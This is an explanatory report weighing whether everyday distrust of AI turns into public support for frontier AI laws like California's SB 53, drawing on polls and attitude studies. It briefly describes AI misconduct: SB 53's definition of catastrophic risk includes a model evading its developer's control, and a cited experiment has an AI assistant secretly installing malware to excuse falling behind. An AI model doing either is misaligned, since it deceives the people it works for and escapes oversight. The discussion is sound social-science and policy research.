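# Does distrust of everyday AI become support for frontier AI regulation?

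## What everyday distrust and frontier regulation mean, and how one could lead to the other

Most people encounter artificial intelligence (AI) through ordinary products and their side effects, such as a chatbot on a phone, software used to decide benefits claims, a faked video of a candidate, or a data center at the edge of town. Many dislike what they encounter. Since 2025, three US states have passed laws about risks few people have experienced: that the most powerful AI models could help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer networks on their own, or escape their developers' control. Campaigners for such laws hope the wider dislike of AI will help their cause. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a surge of bipartisan discontent with AI companies as a new opportunity for AI safety advocates, who work to prevent disasters from advanced AI.

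Everyday distrust means distrust of AI that comes from its ordinary uses and visible side effects, such as chatbots, automated decisions, deepfakes, job losses and data centers. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control. Frontier regulation is law that gives frontier AI developers duties meant to reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety testing, audits and incident reports.

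### A grievance and a rule, side by side

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, is the prime example of frontier regulation. According to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

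Under the same law, a frontier model is a broad-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do if it does. For example, they must have a way of judging whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, and they must publish a summary of the result when they release the model. These duties apply even if no one has yet been harmed.

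A chatbot that harms a child may or may not come from a frontier developer. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), a paper by campaigners and policy researchers on how to talk to the public about AI risk, discusses the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who had confided in chatbots. Setzer's chatbot came from Character.AI, which makes companion bots, and Raine's came from OpenAI, so only Raine's case gives people a grievance against a frontier developer. SB 53 would not count either death as a catastrophe. Its threshold applies to a single incident, so even a hundred such deaths in separate incidents would not qualify. Legislators tend to write separate bills for these harms. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted that some states were considering bills on frontier models while others focused on companion chatbots, mental health treatment or automated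 decisions.

Complaints about data centers are even further removed from frontier regulation. Data centers use a great deal of electricity, and the cost of upgrading the grid sometimes ends up on every customer's bill, as the newsletter Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* explains. Utilities, cloud companies, rate regulators and zoning boards fight over these issues. A zoning board can refuse the building but has no say over what the models inside can do, and testing those models for bioweapons risks does not lower power bills.

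### Four links from dislike to law

Spillover is the causal claim that everyday distrust raises support for frontier regulation above what it would otherwise be. For that extra support to end in a statute, four things have to hold:

1. People distrust the AI they meet in use.
2. They support frontier rules when someone asks them.
3. The subject has enough salience to affect votes or lobbying.
4. A law passes.

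Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they answer when asked about it.

People may never come to distrust AI itself. When an algorithm cuts a worker's hours, the worker may blame the employer, and a household with a higher bill may blame the utility. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less stable, rather than as a problem in itself. People who see it this way could just as well direct their anger at rents or wages.

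People who distrust AI may still not want rules for frontier AI. According to Understanding AI, some of AI's opponents regard warnings about human extinction as industry hype, and someone who holds that view has little reason to want a law against the danger. Apparent support for regulation can also depend on question wording effects, which are changes in poll results caused by how a question is put and which arguments it mentions. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different responses.

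Many campaigners think salience is the weakest link in the chain. When an issue ranks low with the public, Trippenbach and colleagues argue, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome, and a well-funded industry has the advantage. A 2026 forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, compares a protest with a petition. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is not quite fair, since signing a petition takes less effort than spending a day at a protest in London, and the town had a single project it could stop.

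A bill to regulate frontier AI can still be vetoed or weakened. California's legislature passed SB 1047, the best-known test of frontier regulation, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as its milder successor. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Industry leaders are also putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) The last obstacle is preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing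 their own rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state rules on frontier AI.

A frontier law can also pass without this public pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. California, New York and Illinois now have frontier laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Popular distrust, persuasion among insiders, or both could have produced these laws, and their existence alone doesn't show which.

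### Three routes by which distrust could carry over

The simplest possibility is that people have one overall feeling about AI, which affects how they answer every question about it. Psychologists have found something close to this. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments in which people were told about an error by a government algorithm or a human official, in areas such as disability and unemployment benefits. People generalized more readily from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person. The experiments suggest that this is because AI systems seem more alike to outsiders than people do. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested moral judgment instead of competence. Participants read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse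 for falling behind. When the assistant was an AI, its misconduct lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but a human assistant's misconduct did not lower their opinion of humans in general.

Neither set of experiments measured support for a law. Distrust based on AI's failures could also reduce fear of its power, since someone who has watched a chatbot bungle a simple request may conclude that AI is too incompetent to threaten civilization. Understanding AI describes this tension on the left, between critics who think companies exaggerate AI's progress and safety advocates who worry because the progress is real.

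Researchers also disagree about whether people have a single attitude to AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of 1,100 people in Germany, found that perceived benefit fell as perceived risk rose across many imagined uses of AI. This fits the idea of an overall feeling, and older work on other technologies found a similar pattern. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, built a twelve-item questionnaire that measures a single attitude to AI, whatever the application. But they set out to build a one-dimensional scale, so it is weak evidence that the attitude itself has one dimension. Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, reviewed 51 studies of such scales and found versions with one to six dimensions. If attitudes to AI have many dimensions, a person could hate customer-service bots and have no view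 on testing AI models for bioweapons risks.

Distrust of the companies is a narrower route, and perhaps a more reliable one. A parent who believes that a company released a chatbot knowing it could hurt children has a specific reason to doubt that company's assurances about its next model. Because the doubt is about the company's honesty, the two products need not be similar. But the parent has to connect them, either because one company makes both or because the parent blames "big tech" as a whole.

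Even then, support can depend on the kind of law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that SB 53 has companies design and disclose their own safety practices because they hold most of the technical expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. A voter who distrusts the companies might welcome the verification but object to letting them set their own practices. That voter could favor a stricter law, or oppose SB 53 because they see it as a favor to industry.

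Organized groups can form alliances without anyone changing their mind. A union worried about jobs can back a frontier bill because safety advocates will support it in return, or because both want the same companies controlled in some way. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, went on strike in 2023 partly over digital replicas of performers and endorsed SB 1047 in 2024, according to Understanding AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to put this kind of trade into one bill, which would ban new data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Opponents of local construction would get a halt to it, and everyone else would get something to bargain with. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger, a spokesperson for the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, divides AI skeptics' concerns into acute harms and existential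 threats. An alliance has to offer something to people with each kind of concern.

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for spillover, combining public anger with this kind of coalition. They argue that complaints from many constituencies add up to "policy demand", and that legislators responding to suicides linked to chatbots may turn to testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. Those tools would also work against catastrophic risk. Their precedent is "the environment", a term that eventually brought together air quality, biodiversity and energy security. They offer it as an aid to thinking, not a forecast, and say the process is not automatic. Because they are recommending a campaign strategy, their argument is best read as a hypothesis.

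### Three ways it could fail

Crowding out, the opposite of spillover, is the claim that attention to one AI problem reduces attention to another. This could happen among the public, if a vivid story about a child makes people think less about an abstract one about a pathogen. It could also happen in legislatures, if members who have passed a chatbot bill feel that they have dealt with AI for the year. Hornberger told Transformer that a big wave of state policy was addressing immediate harms. That wave would be consistent with crowding out, but equally consistent with growing demand for AI laws of every kind.

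People angry about AI can also get everything they demand without affecting frontier developers. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that campaigns will stall at age restrictions for chatbots or at symbolic bans, which calm the public without giving government any new ability to inspect a model. In a clearer case, a developer withdrew a data center proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, then turned to a similar project a hundred miles north, according to Understanding AI. The residents of Matthews got what they wanted, but the country's supply of computing power stayed about the same.

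Finally, people may distrust the regulator too. Dreksler and colleagues conclude from a review of surveys that the public supports AI regulation but trusts neither companies nor governments to do it well on their own. Frontier regulation depends heavily on government competence, and much of it happens out of public view. Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public gets only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027, which may not satisfy people who distrust both companies and government. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An audit might reassure people who distrust both, though under the Illinois law the developer hires the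 auditor.

### What would count for and against spillover

A study would show spillover if it found that people whose everyday distrust rises come to support frontier rules more than similar people whose distrust stays the same. A poll that finds both high distrust and high support isn't enough, since people might want AI tested for bioweapons risks because they fear bioweapons. An experiment could raise distrust by showing a random half of its participants a story about a harmful chatbot. The extra support should be specific to AI rules. If the story raised support for regulating airlines by the same amount, it would have made people more supportive of regulation in general.

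A study would count against spillover if it was large enough to detect a modest effect and found none, or if the chatbot story lowered support for frontier rules, which would be direct evidence of crowding out. In politics, the case for spillover would be stronger if groups with everyday grievances spent their own money and members' time on a frontier bill, and weaker if they stopped campaigning once they got their age limit or zoning vote.

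No single method covers the whole chain from everyday distrust to support for frontier regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked more than 14,000 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. This design can establish which features increase support, but not that worry about AI causes support for regulation, because the researchers measured each person's worry rather than assigning it. Their questions also concerned AI regulation in general, with examples from workplaces, policing and war, rather than rules for frontier developers.

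| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National surveys | How common everyday distrust is, and how many people back frontier rules when asked | Whether the same people hold both views, and whether either view affects a vote |
| Individual-level studies | Whether people with more everyday distrust are likelier to back frontier rules | Cause, since a third trait such as general caution could produce both |
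| Experiments | Whether raising one worry changes support for rules about another | Whether the effect lasts, and whether anyone acts on it |
| Legislative fights | Which groups lobbied, what they traded, and which provisions survived | What the wider public wanted or noticed |
| Elections | Whether AI moved votes and money, as in local votes on data centers | Which worry about AI did the moving, since candidates stand for many things at once |
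| Demands of organized groups | Whether the groups' remedies could fit in one bill | Whether members would follow their leaders into an alliance |

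## National surveys: how many people distrust AI and how many want frontier rules

About five weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults about AI. (NORC is a research organization at the University of Chicago. Neither it nor the Associated Press campaigns on AI.) Sixty-four percent said AI in the US was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans.

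Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the same poll, adds that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. "Human control" could mean stopping a model from escaping its developer or having a person check a decision about someone's benefits, so the similar figures don't necessarily show that catastrophic worries are as common as everyday ones. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*. Theusch has both kinds of worry, but the poll can't show whether one led to the other.

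### Everyday harms

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the gap depended on which answers people could choose. The Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life. 37% chose that answer, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% chose more harm and 34% more good.

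Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. People worry less about their own work. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, 41% of workers were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Among all respondents to that survey, 49% opposed a new data center in their area and 21% supported one.

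Roser included only probability surveys, in which the pollster selects people at random. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, and the results can be badly wrong. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which one in five American adults under 30 appeared to believe that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, and only 3% agreed. YouGov, which has asked about AI and human extinction since 2023, uses an opt-in panel and weights the answers to match the population. Its trends are probably more reliable than the percentages in any single poll, since much of the bias should stay the same from one poll to the next.

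### Catastrophic risk

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. The question includes both "could" and "potentially", so someone who puts the danger at one in a hundred could reasonably answer "very concerned".

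Questions about likelihood get lower numbers. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% said extinction from AI was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Events over the summer may explain some of the gap, but "moderate" is also an easier standard to meet than "likely".

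In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a survey of 2,000 adults. The institute is a nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems, so it has an interest in showing wide public concern. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, reports that 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Before answering, respondents had read that superhuman AI might follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits.

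The same survey asked about dangers from AI that only matches human experts, and the answers barely differed from one danger to another. Sixty-four percent said systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways were a good reason not to build it, and 61% said the same of mass unemployment. Perhaps people have one overall feeling about AI, as spillover would require. Or they may have agreed with whatever danger the survey listed. Large majorities also agreed with the benefits, with 83% calling curing diseases a good reason to build it.

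Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

### Support for rules

Support for safety rules is higher than either kind of worry. In September, 86% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Support is just as high on questions closer to frontier regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, based on a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026, reports that 89% support requiring companies to disclose safety tests of their most powerful systems. The same share wanted outside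 review before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

The AI Policy Institute tried to make the choice harder by including counterarguments and alternatives in *The AI Safety Majority*, its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The institute favors regulation, so its results deserve suspicion, but Quinnipiac, which has no such position, found similar support.

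Support for stopping AI development depends much more on the wording. Just under two-thirds of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to pause development. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, similarly reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

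Few of these questions cover drawbacks of regulation other than slower progress, or who would write the standards, a task SB 53 largely leaves to the companies. Broad support for regulation also doesn't reliably predict views on a specific bill, as the competing polls on SB 1047 showed.

### Which worry comes first

None of these polls made people choose between fear for their jobs and fear of losing control of AI. Quinnipiac University came closest in September, when it asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose humans (52%) than AI agents (33%). Frontier laws such as SB 53 cover both dangers, but some respondents may have been thinking of harms outside those laws, such as scams or surveillance.

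In March 2026, YouGov asked people to rate many worries on the same scale, though the questions were about technology in general, not just AI. Everyday worries were about twice as common as worry about human extinction. Eighty-four percent were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% on privacy and 79% on children's development, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

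Voters rank AI of any kind low among political issues. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll listed it among their top two. Jain calculates that a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues, although most people had an opinion on it and half said it was moving too fast. Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress had made him a top target of the AI industry, founded the new group that sponsored the poll. The group presumably wanted AI to rank higher, which makes its last place more believable.

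### What has changed since 2023

For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults on a single day in April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause. It used an opt-in sample, adjusted statistically to resemble the adult population. Elsey and Moss doubted that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction think about it much, so they asked how much people worried about AI from day to day. Seventy-two percent worried little or not at all.

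In a 2023 survey, 48% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected more harm than good. By September 2026, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good. Opinion has probably become more negative, but the two surveys used different questions and samples. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023, which described AI as computers that can think for themselves, found that only 9% expected more good than harm. Differences between pollsters in 2023 were as large as the apparent change since then.

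The same problem affects questions about extinction. Elsey and Moss found that 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten. In a YouGov poll from about the same time that set no deadline, 44% called AI-caused extinction very or somewhat likely. The two-thirds in Politico's poll may therefore partly reflect its wording.

Much of the support for regulating AI came before the big rise in everyday distrust. In April 2023, 70% of respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and 51% supported a pause on some AI research, about as many as in Politico's poll three years later. A Harris-MITRE poll that Elsey and Moss cite had already found 82% support for government regulation in November 2022. At about that time, only 38% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned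 than excited about AI. However, support for regulating AI in general is not the same as support for frontier rules.

### Did grievances or warnings raise the fear?

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher quit and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, then called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, as Landymore recounts. Quinnipiac's September 30 release opens with recent warnings about rogue AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and go beyond what their developers intended. If this news frightened people, it did so directly, and their fear could have risen just as much even if they all liked the chatbots they used.

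The best test is to compare answers to questions that pollsters have repeated over time. Semafor reports one such trend from Gallup and Bentley University, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports another.

| What people said | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 | Pew Research Center |
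| AI does more harm than good | 31% in 2025 | Nearly 40% in May 2026 | Semafor |
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% in February–March 2026 | 68% in June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 | YouGov |
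| Concerned about AI ending humanity (conservatives) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 | YouGov |

Fear of extinction probably rose among liberals between March and September, but the rise would be hard to attribute to everyday distrust, which barely changed over those months. In YouGov's March survey, 46% of Democrats were concerned that *a technology* would end the human race. That should include anyone with the same fear about AI, yet in September 61% of liberals were concerned that AI would do so. But Democrats and liberals are different groups, and people don't always answer polls consistently. Asking the same extinction question just before and just after the September warnings would be a cleaner test.

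Party politics may explain part of the pattern. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, so his supporters heard the warnings along with a reason to dismiss them. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no partisan difference over a pause, and slightly more Republicans than Democrats named AI as the most likely cause of extinction. According to a Pew report that Roser lists, Democrats have since also become more worried than Republicans about AI and jobs. Both worries grew on the left, perhaps because one spilled over into the other, or perhaps because people followed their party on every question about AI.

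The September warnings came too late to explain the support for rules. Verasight's 89% dates from June, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 registered voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development to racing countries like China. Earlier warnings could have helped build that support. The 2023 open letter came during Pew's one big jump in everyday concern, but many people were also trying chatbots for the first time then, so the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the chatbots.

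### Other countries

Americans are among the most pessimistic about AI in Ipsos' international comparison, *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. It reports that 35% of them think AI's impact on society today is negative and 10% think it is positive, while most call it mixed. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

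Gallup also found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, as Gault reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). Using AI may make people warier of it, though rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. In 2023, YouGov found a similar pattern within the US, where 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users may have a better idea of what AI can do. Bad experiences with chatbots are an unlikely explanation, since most people stop using a tool they dislike.

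YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about AI in September 2026. The timing is consistent with the news directly increasing worry, but Britons also have their own complaints about AI.

### Why two majorities don't show a cause

In September's Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 86% supported independent safety standards. At least 39% of respondents must have held both views, because the two shares add up to 139%. If the views were unrelated, about 46% would have held both. At least 33% supported the standards without expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

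Some evidence suggests that distrust of AI and support for regulating it go together. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 83% of people with a very negative view of AI thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of people with a very positive view. Distrust of everyday AI could explain the 40-point gap, but so could fear of extinction or general caution about new technology, since either could make someone dislike AI and want it regulated.

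## Individual-level studies: whether the same people hold both views

If distrust of everyday AI leads to support for frontier AI regulation, people who distrust the AI they encounter should support that regulation more than otherwise similar people do. Surveys that record both views from each person can show whether the two are correlated, but finding otherwise similar people to compare is harder.

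### How much distrust could explain

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults, 600 distrust everyday AI, and 80% of those 600 support a rule requiring frontier developers to test their models. Among the other 400, 65% support the rule. Total support is therefore 480 plus 260 people, or 74% of the country. If the distrustful adults supported the rule at the same rate as everyone else, the total would be 65%. Distrust therefore accounts for at most 9 of the 74 points, even though most adults in the country are distrustful.

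Even those 9 points could have another cause. Suppose that 90% of cautious people support the rule and 50% of less cautious people do, whether or not they distrust AI. Suppose also that cautious people are more likely to distrust AI. The same country could then look like this:

| Invented example | Cautious people who support the rule | Less cautious people who support it | All supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
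| Distrust everyday AI | 405 of 450 (90%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Don't distrust it | 135 of 150 (90%) | 125 of 250 (50%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |

The gap between 80% and 65% remains, even though distrust has no effect on support. If every chatbot became trustworthy, support would stay at 74%. Caution is a confounder, meaning that it affects both distrust and support and so creates a link between them. Researchers can remove this link by comparing people who are equally cautious, as each column of the table does. Regression, the usual statistical method, adjusts for many traits at once, but only for traits that the survey measured.

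Confounding can also make an effect look smaller than it is. The 9-point limit holds only if distrustful people would, without their distrust, have supported the rule at least as much as everyone else. If many of them dislike government rules in general, distrust could be adding more support than the gap shows.

Surveys contain both patterns. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They measured four general values, including aversion to risk and techno-skepticism, which covers views such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Adding these values to their model increased the share of variation it explained in support for government regulation of AI from 8% to 20%. General outlook is therefore a serious alternative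 to spillover as an explanation.

Older and more conservative respondents were warier of using AI but less supportive of government regulation of it. People with higher incomes or analytical jobs were more supportive of AI and also more likely to want it regulated. Whether people thought AI would benefit them or society made little difference to their support for regulation. Without perceived benefit, the model still explained 19% of the variation in that support.

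Attitude to technology may be a more relevant confounder than general caution. In this survey, techno-skeptics were less supportive of using AI, while risk-averse people were somewhat more supportive. A survey testing for spillover should therefore measure attitudes to both technology and risk.

### Trust in AI and support for slowing it down

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to the question. It uses a survey of 1,099 American adults to study how trust and perceived risk relate to support for restricting AI. The survey ran from May to July 2023, with a sample chosen to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

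Respondents said how much they trusted chatbots, large language models (the systems behind chatbots), robots and game-playing AI. Their average answer is a reasonable measure of everyday distrust, although it leaves out automated decisions and job losses. Separate questions covered trust in AI companies, such as whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits. The researchers measured trust in government by combining one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI development. They measured perceived risk by averaging four answers about whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, people in the US or future generations.

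The survey also measured support for two kinds of policy on a scale from 1 to 7. One was slowing AI development, through public campaigns or government regulation. The other was a set of bans on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on making AI sentient. Average support was 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for the bans, both a little above the midpoint.

The table shows how strongly each measure is associated with support for slowing down, and then with support for the bans. Positive numbers mean that people who scored higher on the measure were more supportive. All the adjusted figures also control for demographics, politics and exposure to AI.

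| Measure | Unadjusted | Adjusted for the other kinds of trust | Also adjusted for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 / −0.38 | −0.37 / −0.39 | −0.18 / −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 / −0.26 | −0.27 / −0.11 | −0.14 / no clear link |
| Trust in government (three questions) | No clear link | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.16 / 0.12 |
| Trust in government (one question) | −0.28 / −0.20 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
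| Perceived risk | 0.60 / 0.64 | Not included | 0.49 / 0.59 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ. People who were one standard deviation less trusting of AI than otherwise similar people scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI down, or about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. Less trusting people were also more supportive of bans on AI far more capable than the chatbots they knew, as the spillover hypothesis predicts.

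The association shrinks by half or more once the model includes perceived risk, and a single survey can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Distrust of chatbots may make people see AI as dangerous and therefore want limits, in which case adjusting for perceived risk hides part of the effect of distrust. Alternatively, people who already feared AI may distrust chatbots and want limits because of that fear, in which case the adjustment removes an association that distrust didn't cause.

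The measure of perceived risk also combines fear of extinction and fear of personal harm into one score, but a test of spillover needs to separate them. People who agreed with one of the four statements tended to agree with the others. This is consistent with a single overall feeling about AI, but it makes the effect of each worry hard to isolate.

Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Agreeing with the statements about risks and bans always meant seeing more risk or favoring a ban, so this tendency may have inflated the 0.64 association between them. It can't explain why people who distrusted AI favored bans, because someone who agrees with everything would say both that they trust AI and that it should be banned.

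A bigger limitation is that Bullock and colleagues didn't ask about safety tests, audits or incident reports. Bans on advanced AI go much further than SB 53, which isn't meant to slow development. They found that distrust is associated with wanting less AI, which isn't quite the same as wanting frontier regulation.

### Distrust of companies and distrust of government

People who distrusted AI companies were more supportive of slowing AI down, perhaps because they doubted that companies would restrain themselves. Among people with similar trust in companies and AI, those who distrusted the government were less supportive of both slowdowns and bans.

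On the single question about trust, before any adjustment, people who trusted government more were less supportive of restrictions. The association turns positive only after adjusting for their other kinds of trust, because people who trusted government also tended to trust companies and AI.

Many people distrust AI, the companies that make it and the government. For someone one standard deviation below average on all three kinds of trust, the figures in the middle column add up to 0.41 standard deviations more support for slowing down (0.37 + 0.27 − 0.23) and 0.30 more for bans. Distrust of government offsets more than a third of the support that goes with distrust of AI and its makers. These sums are only a rough guide because they treat the associations as separate effects.

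Doubts about whether government can regulate AI may matter more than distrust. The association was less than half as strong when Bullock and colleagues dropped the two questions about government's power and kept only the one about trust. Campaigners who want to turn anger at AI companies into support for a law may therefore have to persuade people that the law can be enforced. Chatbot scandals blamed on weak regulators could make that harder.

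The pattern may also have changed after 2023, because the federal government has since opposed state rules on frontier AI. People who trust the federal government may no longer be more likely to want those rules.

### Whether separate worries go together

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) examines how a set of opinions relate to one another. It uses a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, which a polling company carried out for the federal government in June 2023.

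They used a Bayesian network, a diagram with a point for each survey answer and arrows between some of the points. An arrow connects two answers if knowing one helps predict the other, even after accounting for the answers around them. The researchers ran a computer search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, looking each time for a diagram that fit well with as few arrows as possible. They built the final diagram from the arrows that kept appearing. They also ruled out arrows in impossible directions, such as from an opinion about AI to someone's age. The arrows show which answers help predict others, but not whether one causes another.

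One of the strongest links was between an everyday worry and a catastrophic one. An estimated 56% of people who strongly agreed that AI would spread misinformation also strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 19% of those who strongly disagreed, based on the network model.

The link between fear of uncontrollable AI and support for a law was much weaker. People with this fear were more likely to call the EU's AI rules too lax, and people who called the rules too lax were more likely to want legal requirements for AI. But 90% of the sample wanted legal requirements, which left little room for spillover to increase support. Multiplying the probabilities across these two steps gives support of about 91% among people who strongly feared losing control and 88% among those who strongly rejected that fear.

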